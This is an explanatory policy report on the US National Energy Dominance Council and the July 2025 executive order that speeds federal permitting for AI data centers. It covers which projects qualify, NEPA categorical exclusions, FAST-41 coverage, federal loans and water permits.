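# The US National Energy Dominance Council and the July 2025 Executive Order on Data Center Permitting

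## The Energy Dominance Council and the projects the July 2025 order covers

The National Energy Dominance Council is an advisory body in the Executive Office of the President. President Donald Trump created it on February 14, 2025. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", which directs federal agencies to make it easier to build large AI data centers and the power supply and equipment they depend on. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and cannot change a statute or appropriate money. Departments and agencies are responsible for carrying out the July 2025 order, and the heads of several of them sit on the Council.

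### Who sits on the Council and what it does

Executive Order 14213, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), names nineteen members to the Council. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum is chair and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is vice chair. The secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce and Transportation are also members, along with the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The remaining members are White House officials, including the budget director, the national security adviser and the heads of the Council on Environmental Quality and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The president can add others. The Energy Dominance Council reports to the Office of the White House Chief of Staff.

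The council's standing task is to advise the president on producing more energy and on improving the permitting, generation, distribution and export of "all forms of American energy". It also had 100 days, until May 25, 2025, to complete a list of tasks. These included advising on how agencies could use their existing powers to raise electricity capacity quickly, approve gas pipelines to places such as New England and Alaska, reopen closed power plants and bring small modular nuclear reactors online. The order that created the council mentions AI once and does not mention data centers. Its opening policy statement lists the aim to "lead the world in artificial intelligence" as one of several reasons for expanding energy production, alongside lowering inflation and reviving manufacturing.

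Order 14213 does not let the Council issue a permit, spend money on a project or overrule an agency. It does require agencies to cooperate with the Council and supply information that the chair reasonably requests. In practice the Council has worked as a go-between. In an interview at CSIS, a Washington research institute, its executive director, Jarrod Agen, described it as a very small team drawn from industry, "a start up within the White House" (*The National Energy Dominance Council*, 2025). He said companies bring it projects that are stuck in some department. Richard Goldberg, who helped set up the Council, said it had helped cut the time needed to start projects from years to days (Cai and Lefebvre, *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council*, 2025). These are officials' accounts of their own work, and outsiders have had little evidence to check them against. *Trump's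 Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (Elder, 2026), a hostile magazine essay, complains that the Council operates in secrecy.

That complaint has some support, because the Council appears never to have published its main written product, a recommended National Energy Dominance Strategy. Order 14213 requires the Council to give the president this strategy, with long-range goals, but sets no deadline. The Department of Energy's *About NEDC* web page lists the strategy among the Council's tasks but offers no copy. *One Year In* (2026), a profile by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, does not include it among the Council's accomplishments up to May 2026. The Council may have delivered one privately, since the order requires only that the president receive it.

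The July 2025 order never mentions the Council, but it gives work to the departments or offices of seven of the Council's nineteen members. The Commerce Secretary is to arrange financial support, the EPA Administrator is to revise environmental rules, and the secretaries of the Interior, Energy and Defense are to offer federal land. The Council on Environmental Quality and the Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinate parts of the work. When these officials act under the order, they use their own agencies' legal authority, even if the Council pressed for the action.

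Agen's interview shows how easily the two can be confused. Agen described a three-phase plan to stabilize the grid, then make it more efficient, then expand it with nuclear plants and data centers built in step. As an example of stabilizing the grid, Agen cited emergency orders to keep coal plants running. The Department of Energy issues those orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

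### The Council's own record on power for data centers

The Council has taken one action on data centers under its own name. It concerns PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market across 13 states, from New Jersey to Chicago, and in Washington, DC. In mid-January 2026, Burgum, Wright and the governors of all 13 states signed a Statement of Principles on PJM, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. They wanted PJM to hold an emergency auction by September 2026 to buy power from new plants. Under the terms described in the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), new plants would get 15 years of assured revenue, PJM would limit what existing plants could earn in its capacity market, and data centers would pay for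 the plants built for them whether or not they used the power. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) put the new generation at more than $15 billion and said technology companies had committed to fund it.

The statement could urge PJM to act but not compel it, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Trump Administration and Mid-Atlantic Region Governors Announce Emergency Reliability Action*, a commentary from the law firm Pillsbury, and a binding mandate would have to come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates wholesale power markets. PJM did design an auction and planned to take offers from September 30, 2026. FERC approved the plan only in part, out of concern over who would bear the costs, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.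 FERC suspended the auction for five months. Under the amended plan described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would open on March 1, 2027.

The auction may also be far smaller than its backers expected. PJM first planned to cover a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies put the possible purchase at as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If the $15 billion figure was based on the original target, 630 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion at the same rate. When Tiber Creek Group credited the Council in May 2026 with having "deployed" over $15 billion, no auction had yet raised that money. It is also uncertain how much the Council contributed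 to the auction. PJM Inside Lines traces the plan to PJM's own board and calls it "consistent with" the January principles.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is better known, but the Council's part in it is hard to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades these require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity, to make backup generation available in emergencies, and to hire and train local workers. The commitments remain voluntary, though Trump declared in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge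 Proclamation* (2026) that they carry out national policy.

On July 23, 2026, exactly a year after the data center order, Trump announced an expansion of the pledge at EPA headquarters, with Wright and the EPA Administrator, Lee Zeldin. The White House counted more than 200 additional utilities, developers, cooperatives and states in *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). Twyman, in *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers*, put the number at nearly 200 and reported that 23 governors, all Republicans, had signed. Adding utilities filled a gap because they and state regulators set household electricity rates, which technology companies do not, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*. The White House says the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered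 to US homes and businesses, but that figure doesn't measure how much the signers have reduced anyone's bill. Energy market experts told Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*, that the original pledge would not shield households. In the week of the expansion, a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that Twyman describes as similar to the pledge. It would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for their own power, but would not require them to do it.

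The March fact sheet and the release that EPA (2026) issued in July both mention the Council in connection with the PJM agreement, but neither credits it with the pledge. Wright and Zeldin are Council members, but they appeared at the president's July event as heads of their departments. The term that makes companies pay for power they do not use was already in the January principles. Judging only from that resemblance, the Council's staff may well have helped draft the pledge. One plausible contributor was Peter Lake, the Council's senior director of power and a former head of the Texas utility commission. Siegel and Tamborrino (2026) described him as heavily involved in the president's energy and AI agenda in *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump’s Energy Dominance Council*, published the day after the July event.

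### The July 2025 order and the one it replaced

Trump signed the data center order on the day the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a document of about 90 policy recommendations. The plan's second part, on infrastructure, starts from the premise that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build at the speed required, as quoted by Davis Polk (2025). Much of what the order instructs also appears in the plan as recommendations. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* identifies proposals in both for new exclusions from environmental review, a special water permit, and lighter air, water and waste rules. It also notes that neither document expressly directs FERC to do anything, although a data center that draws on the grid depends on rules that FERC oversees. The plan does address the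 grid in other ways, opposing the early closure of power plants and suggesting the use of existing backup generators during peak demand, as Utility Dive reported.

The July order also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden had signed on January 14, 2025. That order directed agencies to identify federal land suitable for AI infrastructure and related clean energy projects, invite proposals and lease the sites, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. As a condition of the lease, a company building a frontier AI data center had to procure enough new clean generation to match the data center's use in each hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Hourly matching is a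 strict standard because a surplus of solar power at noon cannot offset gas power at midnight. The July order kept the plan to build on federal land but dropped the clean power condition.

Much of the July order concerns reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. There are three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that an agency has found normally has no significant effect, so it needs no detailed study. If an agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short document that leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to an environmental impact statement. The statement is a fuller study of the likely effects and the alternatives, and the public can comment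 on it. Since 2023 the law has allowed one year for an assessment and two for a statement, though these deadlines can be extended. NEPA applies only to major federal actions, meaning those over which the federal government has substantial control and responsibility. A data center on private land that needs no federal permit or money will usually not need a NEPA review.

### Which projects qualify

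The benefits of the July order go to "Qualifying Projects". To qualify, a project must be one of two kinds and pass one of four tests. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

A Data Center Project is a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. Load is the power a customer draws. The White House fact sheet on the pledge equates 17,000 megawatts with 12.75 million homes, and at that ratio 100 megawatts would supply about 75,000 homes. Because the load must be "dedicated" to the listed uses, a 150-megawatt cloud data center that sets aside 80 megawatts for AI would not meet this definition on a literal reading.

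The alternative is a Covered Component Project. Covered Components are the materials, products and infrastructure that Data Center Projects need. The order lists five groups of them: energy infrastructure, power generation equipment, semiconductors, networking equipment, and data storage (including software). A Covered Component Project is either infrastructure made up of these components, such as a transmission line, or a facility whose main purpose is to produce them, such as a chip factory.

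A project of either kind qualifies if any one of these is true:

1. its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as the Secretary of Commerce determines;
2. it involves more than 100 megawatts of added electric load;
3. it protects national security;
4. the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy has designated it a Qualifying Project.

The list is nearly redundant for data centers. A Data Center Project by definition needs more than 100 megawatts of new load, so it automatically passes the load test and does not need to meet the other three. A smaller AI data center is not a Data Center Project, so the other tests don't help it, however much its owner spends. The $500 million test therefore matters mainly for component projects.

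A hypothetical factory draws 15 megawatts, costs $600 million and makes transformers, the devices that change the voltage of electricity between the grid and its users. The order lists transformers as energy infrastructure, so the factory would be a Covered Component Project. It would fail the load test by a wide margin but pass the investment test once the Commerce Secretary accepted that the sponsor had committed the money. Its status as a Covered Component Project is still open to some doubt, because the order defines components by what Data Center Projects need, and most of the factory's transformers might go to ordinary utilities. The order sets no minimum share for data centers, so officials would have to decide how much the sales to utilities matter.

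A hypothetical gas plant that can generate 200 megawatts and costs $400 million would not meet the load test, because it supplies power and adds almost no load, and it would fall $100 million short of the investment threshold. It would need either a designation by one of the four secretaries or a finding that it protects national security, though the order names no official to make that finding and sets no criteria for it. A plant twice the size at twice the cost would qualify on investment alone. The sponsor of the smaller plant could argue that a plant built for a 200-megawatt data center "involves" that much added load, but the more natural reading counts only the power the project itself draws.

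Whether the order covers a gas plant may also depend on whom the plant serves. The entry for generation equipment ends with electrical infrastructure "constructed or otherwise used principally to serve a Data Center Project". Those words could limit only the electrical infrastructure, or every power source in the entry. Greenberg Traurig applies a similar condition to the power sources. On that reading, the order does not cover a gas plant that sells to the general market, even if data centers caused that market's power shortage.

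### Room for wind, solar and batteries

The order names transmission lines, natural gas pipelines and their branches, substations, switchyards, transformers, switchgear and protective equipment as energy infrastructure. For generation, it names gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment, and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". A dispatchable source is one that operators can turn up or down on demand, and a baseload source runs steadily around the clock. The order does not name wind or solar, which are neither dispatchable nor baseload. It does not name hydropower either, but a dam with a dependable flow of water could fit the general phrase.

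The order's text could still be read to cover wind and solar. It defines Covered Components as anything that Data Center Projects require or depend on, "including" a list of items. Lawyers usually take "including" to introduce examples, so the list need not be complete. A solar farm wired directly to a data center is, in the ordinary sense, infrastructure on which the data center depends.

The case against the broad reading of "including" seems stronger. The order has a specific entry for power sources, which ends with a general phrase limited to dispatchable baseload. That limit would have no effect if every kind of power source already counted. The power to designate projects does not solve this, because a secretary can designate only "a Data Center Project or Covered Component Project". Designation excuses a project from the other three tests, but the project must still meet the definitions.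 A secretary would therefore have to adopt the broad reading before designating a solar farm.

The current secretaries have given no sign that they want to read the order broadly enough to include wind and solar. Burgum has criticized both for not being dispatchable, as Richards (2025) reported in *White House launches ‘energy dominance’ council to promote fossil fuels*, and the Department of Energy blamed PJM's troubles partly on policies that favored them over coal, gas and nuclear. Agen told the CSIS audience that intermittent sources "are not the answer". The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a solar developer could not sue under it to be included. A later administration could adopt the broad reading without amending the order. Wind and solar can still benefit indirectly, because the order covers transmission lines that data centers depend on, regardless of which plants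 feed them.

Batteries have a better claim to coverage. A battery is dispatchable but typically runs down within hours, so it is not baseload. However, the entry for generation equipment also includes electrical infrastructure, "including backup power supply", that principally serves a Data Center Project, and a battery installed at a data center fits that description. A large grid battery that serves all customers would need the same broad reading as a solar farm. Unlike the gas plant, though, it draws power when it charges, so the developer of a 150-megawatt battery could at least argue that it passes the load test. The administration has shown no hostility to batteries that work alongside gas. In July 2026 the White House cited as a model the data center developer Crusoe's 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, which it said would run entirely on its own gas generation and battery storage.

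## Financial support and exclusions from environmental review

Section 3 of the July 2025 order directs the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative to support Qualifying Projects financially. The initiative "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. A loan guarantee is a federal promise to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults, and an offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a project produces. Other agencies must tell the Office of Science and Technology Policy about any existing support that Qualifying Projects could use. Section 3 sets no deadline for either task.

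The order appropriates no money, so Commerce can only direct funds that Congress has already provided, and only where the law that provided them allows their use for data centers or data center equipment. A new tax credit would need an act of Congress.

Commerce does not appear to have announced any initiative under section 3. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the programs that other agencies could report were likely to include Department of Energy loan guarantees, Export-Import Bank programs and incentives under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. All of these existed before the order.

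### Federal loans for data center power

The Department of Energy has committed large sums to power projects that could serve data centers. Its lending arm, the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, had about $250 billion to lend, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. The department's *Learn more about Loans* page lists a loan, closed in November 2025, to restart a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), the 800-megawatt restart, with Microsoft as the buyer, was announced in September 2024, ten months before the order.

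In June 2026, the administration announced a much larger commitment, $17.5 billion to speed the development of ten large reactors. McDermott and Daly (2026), in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, reported that the money would pay for components with long lead times, not construction. Seven utilities and energy companies had signed letters of intent, and the department planned to choose five sites with two reactors each. Officials expected the plants to start operating in the mid-2030s, too late to supply data centers that need power this decade.

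In July 2026 the department closed a loan of up to $3.26 billion to the utility AEP Texas for roughly 100 transmission projects. Patteson (2026) linked the loan to demand from data centers in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*. In its summary, the department said the loan's purpose was to lower electricity costs and modernize the Texas grid.

None of this lending appears to depend on the July order. Congress gave the department its lending powers through statutes, and a borrower must meet their terms whether or not it has a Qualifying Project.

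It is also uncertain whether these would be Qualifying Projects. Transmission lines are Covered Components, but the AEP Texas loan averages only about $33 million per project. If the Commerce Secretary judged the projects separately, most would probably fall short of the order's $500 million investment threshold, but the program as a whole would easily meet it. The letter of intent for the reactors may not count as the committed spending that the order requires.

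### How agencies make and borrow exclusions

Section 5 of the order required each relevant agency to list its existing categorical exclusions that could help get Qualifying Projects built. Agencies had to send their lists by August 2, 2025, ten days after the signing, to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA. The order does not require anyone to publish the lists. Agencies can use the exclusions for their own decisions or adopt one another's, and CEQ is to coordinate the creation of new ones.

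In 2023, Congress authorized agencies to adopt one another's categorical exclusions. An agency finds an exclusion that covers its kind of proposed action and consults the agency that wrote it. It then tells the public which exclusion it plans to use and documents the adoption. In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, CEQ chairman Katherine Scarlett (2026) counted more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies.

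Creating a new exclusion takes more work because the agency must justify its finding that the actions normally have no significant effect. The July order lets agencies base that finding on "any sufficient basis", but they must still meet the statute's standard. In the memorandum that CEQ issued as guidance on April 9, 2026, Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not" and asks agencies to compile a written record whose length depends on the likely effects.

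The most direct evidence for an exclusion is past environmental assessments that ended in findings of no significant impact. For example, if an agency had assessed 40 substations and found significant effects only at sites larger than five acres, it could write an exclusion for substations on five acres or less. An agency can also cite another agency's exclusion for similar work, expert judgment, or published research. The agency then consults CEQ, typically for 30 days, and publishes a notice in the Federal Register.

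CEQ's previous guidance, from 2010, required agencies to seek public comment before creating an exclusion. The new guidance leaves that decision to the agency unless another law requires comment. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* warns that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, may still require it. If a court struck down an exclusion because the agency hadn't sought comment, a developer relying on that exclusion could lose time.

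The guidance also allows an agency to combine several exclusions to cover one action, which CEQ used to discourage. An agency that has adopted an exclusion can keep using it after the original agency drops it, as long as the reasons for it still hold. For developers, an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026).

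The guidance is the kind of action section 5 calls for, but the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) did not attribute it to the July order. CEQ's notice of its release, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026), cites Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy", which Trump signed on January 20, 2025. According to the notice, the guidance lacks the force of law.

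### When an exclusion does not apply

Even a valid exclusion may not apply to a particular project. The agency has to check for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning features of the proposal that could make a normally harmless action harmful. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026) let such a circumstance block an exclusion only if the department concludes that it is likely to cause a significant adverse effect, or that the department does not know what the effect would be.

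A wetland on the site of a proposed substation would therefore not automatically rule out an exclusion. The developer could move the foundations so that construction does not affect the wetland. If the department could not tell whether the work would drain the wetland, it could not apply the exclusion and would have to prepare at least an environmental assessment. A developer also cannot divide a large project into small pieces to fit each one within an exclusion.

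Exclusions were already the usual form of review for energy projects. *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka's analysis for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that agencies had categorically excluded 91% of the energy-related federal actions in the dataset. The figure comes from about 31,500 reviews in a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory collection that has incomplete data for some key agencies.

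The 91% figure counts a minor repair and a major power line equally, so it is a poor measure of how often large projects avoid a full review. Larger solar projects were more likely to get closer scrutiny. If the same is true of other types of projects, a new exclusion for large data centers or power plants could matter a good deal, even though it would add few cases to the total.

### The exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors

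On February 2, 2026, the Department of Energy created an exclusion that covers advanced nuclear reactors from siting and construction through operation and decommissioning. To use it, the department must find that a project's design, fuel, operating plans and potential inventory of radioactive material sufficiently reduce the risk of harm outside the site. The project must also show that it can manage its waste and spent fuel under the applicable rules. The exclusion does not limit reactor size, and one project may include several reactors.

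The exclusion could help reactors that supply data centers, but it is not based on the July order. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) cites two executive orders of May 23, 2025: Order 14301, on reactor testing, and Order 14299, on reactors for national security. According to the department's written record supporting the exclusion, it added the exclusion under section 7 of Order 14299 (Department of Energy, 2026).

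The department put the exclusion into effect, then took public comments until March 4. It kept the exclusion in the list it published on July 13, 2026.

The evidence for the exclusion is weaker for commercial power reactors because, by the department's own account, past advanced reactor projects served only for experiments, testing and demonstration. The department reasoned that advanced reactors' fuels and safety features make commercial ones suitable for exclusion too. That may be right, but the department had little direct experience with commercial use, and an opponent in court would probably challenge this point first.

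The exclusion also covers only the department's own decisions. A commercial reactor generally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has separate duties under NEPA.

### Whether any exclusion covers building data centers

The Department of Energy had no exclusion for building data centers as of July 13, 2026, though it may have adopted one since. Each agency keeps its own list of exclusions and, under the April guidance, can add to it without inviting comment, so another agency may have adopted one with little publicity.

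Some entries on the department's list come close to covering data centers. One covers data processing equipment, and another covers support buildings in developed areas, including buildings for "computer and data processing services". A modest server building at a national laboratory could fit, but a campus drawing more than 100 megawatts is hard to describe as a support building. A third entry covers leases and transfers of land, but only if the likely uses would not significantly change the environmental impacts. Leasing vacant land for a large data center would probably fail that condition.

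A better option may be the Coast Guard's exclusion for new construction, which the department adopted on the same day in July. The site must be heavily developed, or previously disturbed land in a developed area. The building must be similar in scale to those nearby, largely comply with local zoning and not substantially increase the number of vehicles at the facility.

The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026) lists battery factories, mineral processing and new facilities beside power plants as example uses. It does not mention data centers, but it makes clear that other uses are possible. A data center on old industrial land next to a large power plant might qualify, but one on open farmland would not.

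The department can already exclude some of the equipment around a data center from environmental review, such as certain substations and battery systems. In June 2026 it also adopted a Department of Agriculture exclusion for power lines. Lines of 230 kilovolts or more qualify only if they run no more than three miles, while lower-voltage lines can run up to 25 miles. A proposed 500-kilovolt line in Maryland, one of the projects the Congressional Research Service lists, would not qualify because it is 67 miles long.

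The National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determination Form* (2026) applies a categorical exclusion to microgrids (small local power networks) at two data center sites in Virginia and South Carolina. The project uses money from the 2021 infrastructure law to add generation and batteries at the sites, but it does not involve building a data center.

### When federal money brings a review

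A project needs no exclusion if the federal role in it is too small to make it a major federal action. Under Section 5(c) of the July order, financial aid does not count as a major federal action if the agency lacks "substantial project-specific control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that the government lacks this control when its aid covers less than 50% of total project costs.

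The statute that section 5(c) cites, 42 U.S.C. 4336e(10)(B)(iii), contains no percentage. It excludes loans, loan guarantees and other aid from NEPA review when an agency does not exercise "sufficient control and responsibility" over the later use of the money "or the effect of the action". The order omits the phrase about effects. An agency might have little control over how a borrower spends the money but still control a project's effects, for example through a loan condition that limits a power plant's emissions. Under the statute, that condition could help make the loan subject to NEPA.

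The order also replaces "sufficient" with "substantial project-specific". "Substantial" has some support in the statute, whose general definition of a major federal action refers to "substantial" federal control, but "project-specific" is the order's own addition. The 50% line is also hard to reconcile with a neighboring provision of the statute, which exempts non-federal projects with "no or minimal Federal funding". Federal funding of 45% would fall below the line, but few people would call it minimal.

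A court would probably give the 50% figure little weight by itself. An executive order cannot amend NEPA, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. Evidence of the agency's actual control would count for more. The Department of Energy included no 50% threshold in its July 2026 procedures. Its examples of aid that does not give the agency enough control are much narrower: a small federal contribution to a project's design, and payments for work the applicant has already completed. A lender that can approve plans or withhold later payments has more influence than in either example, even if its loan covers only a third of the cost.

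The presumption can still matter before any lawsuit, because officials will start from it when they decide whether to review a loan. If they decide against a review, an opponent has to sue and show that the agency had enough control to require one.

A $900 million federal loan for a hypothetical $2 billion data center on private land would cover 45% of the cost, so the lending agency would presume that the loan is not a major federal action. A contract giving the agency a veto over the site plan would be good evidence against that presumption. A $1.1 billion loan would cover 55%, so the presumption would not apply, but the agency would still have to examine how much control it had before treating the loan as a major federal action. If it had enough control, it would look for a categorical exclusion and, if none applied, prepare an environmental assessment or impact statement.

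Suppose the developer takes the $900 million loan but also plans to fill federally protected wetlands, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The presumption still applies to the loan but not to the permit, because a permit is not financial assistance. The Corps must comply with NEPA when deciding whether to issue the permit. Reducing the loan further would not change this, but redesigning the site to avoid the wetlands could remove the need for the permit.

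The Corps might not have to study everything connected to the data center. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a proposed Utah railway, the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil drilling that the railway might encourage. The Department of Energy's procedures apply the ruling especially to projects that the department does not regulate. By that reasoning, the Corps could probably leave out a distant power plant that another company builds to meet the data center's demand. A gas plant on the same campus, built only to run the data center, would be harder to treat as separate.

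## FAST-41, water and air permits, and federal land

A data center that needs a wetlands permit may also need other federal approvals, and each agency works on its own schedule. Section 6 of the July 2025 order tries to bring such projects into FAST-41, a program that puts a large project's federal reviews and permits on one public timetable. The program is named after Title 41 of a 2015 transport law. The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, or Permitting Council, runs it and is a separate agency from the Energy Dominance Council.

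### The two FAST-41 statuses

A transparency project is one that the Permitting Council's executive director has chosen to post on the Federal Permitting Dashboard, a public website. The sponsor doesn't have to apply. The agency leading the review must publish a timetable and tell the public how to take part.

A covered project also gets a timetable, but one with rules for managing it. The project's sponsor must apply for this coverage. The lead agency has 60 days to write a plan coordinating all the reviews. An agency needs the executive director's approval to finish more than 30 days after its original final date. These rules may not constrain agencies much. Between January and March 2026, agencies asked for three such extensions and got all three, according to the Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026). Agencies missed four other dates without following the procedure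 and explained only one of those delays.

The Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Covered Project Eligibility* page lists 19 eligible sectors, including AI, data storage, energy production and electricity transmission. On the standard route, a project must also be subject to NEPA, be likely to need more than $200 million in investment, and not qualify for an abbreviated review under any law. The Council can still accept a project that fails the cost or abbreviated-review condition if it is subject to NEPA and is large and complex enough to benefit from coordination, such as one that needs an environmental impact statement or involves more than two federal agencies.

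The July order adds a first step for projects that are not yet covered. The Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes this step: the executive director may post a Qualifying Project as a transparency project and must then speed its move to covered status. Posting has no cost threshold, but covered status still depends on meeting the statute's criteria. Cost will rarely be the obstacle, since a data center drawing more than 100 megawatts costs far more than the statute's $200 million minimum. More often, the obstacle will be that federal agencies have little or nothing to review.

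FAST-41 does not waive any review or change how thorough it must be. A data center with no federal role has no federal reviews to coordinate. It cannot even become a transparency project, because that status requires a lead agency to be reviewing the project already. A categorically excluded project has little to gain because its review is already short.

FAST-41 has nonetheless covered at least one project that an agency planned to review using categorical exclusions under NEPA, the Cobra gas development in an East Texas national forest. The Forest Service expected a combination of exclusions to make its review 67% faster than an environmental assessment. That time saving comes from the exclusions, which the Forest Service could have used without FAST-41.

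Through March 2026, the Permitting Council had not used the order's transparency route for data centers. All 31 transparency projects active that quarter were mines. The Energy Dominance Council has a formal role in choosing mining projects because a March 2025 order on minerals directed its chair to submit them for the dashboard. The July order gives the chair no such role for data centers.

### The first two data centers

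On April 2, 2026, the Permitting Council (2026) announced the first data center with FAST-41 coverage, QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 in Henrico County, Virginia. Four data center buildings already operate on the campus, and QTS wants to add two more. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal review. QTS expects to start construction by January 2028, up to 21 months after the project gained coverage.

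The second project, the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, is far larger. It gained coverage on June 16, 2026, again with the Corps as the lead agency. The developer, SB Energy, plans 10 gigawatts of data centers with new gas generation and grid upgrades. Ten gigawatts is 100 times the order's load threshold and, at the White House's ratio, as much power as 7.5 million homes use.

It is not entirely clear how much of the campus would be on federal land. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a redevelopment of the Department of Energy's old Portsmouth site and nearby private land. The council's *Current FAST-41 Covered Projects* page, however, puts the data center complex on 2,700 acres of private land next to the site. If the page is right, the department may have no lease to review for the data center itself, but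 the Corps would still have to decide on the water permit.

That list showed no third data center in late November 2026. None of the six latest announcements on the Permitting Council home page, dated October 14 to November 12, appears to be about one either.

### Whether FAST-41 makes reviews faster

In a summary of its work since 2021, the Permitting Council said that FAST-41 projects reached a final decision nearly 18 months sooner, on average, than projects outside the program. The claim predates both data centers. The Council's *Annual Report to Congress FY2024* (2025) gives a smaller gap of about ten months. Seven covered projects that completed environmental impact statements that year took an average of 2.8 years, compared with a benchmark of 3.6 years.

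Neither figure shows how much time FAST-41 saved. *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*, a George Washington University analysis, cautions that projects in the program differ from others in size and complexity. Greater complexity would tend to slow their reviews. However, sponsors that apply for coverage may have better-prepared plans than those that don't, which would make the program look more effective than it is. Both figures also concern full environmental impact statements, and a data center that needs only a short assessment has less time to save.

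The program's timetables are discouraging. Half of the 46 covered projects with timetables at the end of March 2026 had longer schedules than originally planned, including 14 with extensions of more than a year. Another 22 had the same schedule, and one had a shorter one. Data centers might do better, because at least 15 of the 52 active projects were wind or solar, which the administration disfavors. In December 2025, when the program was ten years old, a container port in Baltimore became the first covered project to finish every federal permitting action early, according to the Permitting Council's *Year One Trump Administration FAST-41 Accomplishments* (2026).

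### Water permits

The Corps issues nationwide permits for work that does minimal harm to waters protected by the Clean Water Act, and developers can use them without a full individual application. The July order and the AI Action Plan both raised the idea of a special water permit for data centers, but the Corps made a smaller change.

On January 8, 2026, the Corps finalized 57 nationwide permits, which took effect on March 15, 2026, and run for five years. One of them, Nationwide Permit 39 for commercial developments, now lists data centers among its examples. Data centers were already eligible, and the Corps did not change the permit's scope, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026), a law firm's summary. The permit has long allowed a project to cause the loss of no more than half an acre of non-tidal waters. A developer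 whose plans would fill 0.4 acres of wetland could therefore use it, subject to other conditions, but one who needed to fill two acres would have to seek an individual permit or redesign the site.

In *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, describes the change as a separate permit pathway and objects that the Corps opened a shortcut for data centers "without assessing the distinct environmental impacts of such facilities". According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the Corps says commenters had asked it to make clear that the existing permit covered data centers. The Corps relies on the permit's limits, advance notice of some projects and compensation for some losses to keep the harm minimal.

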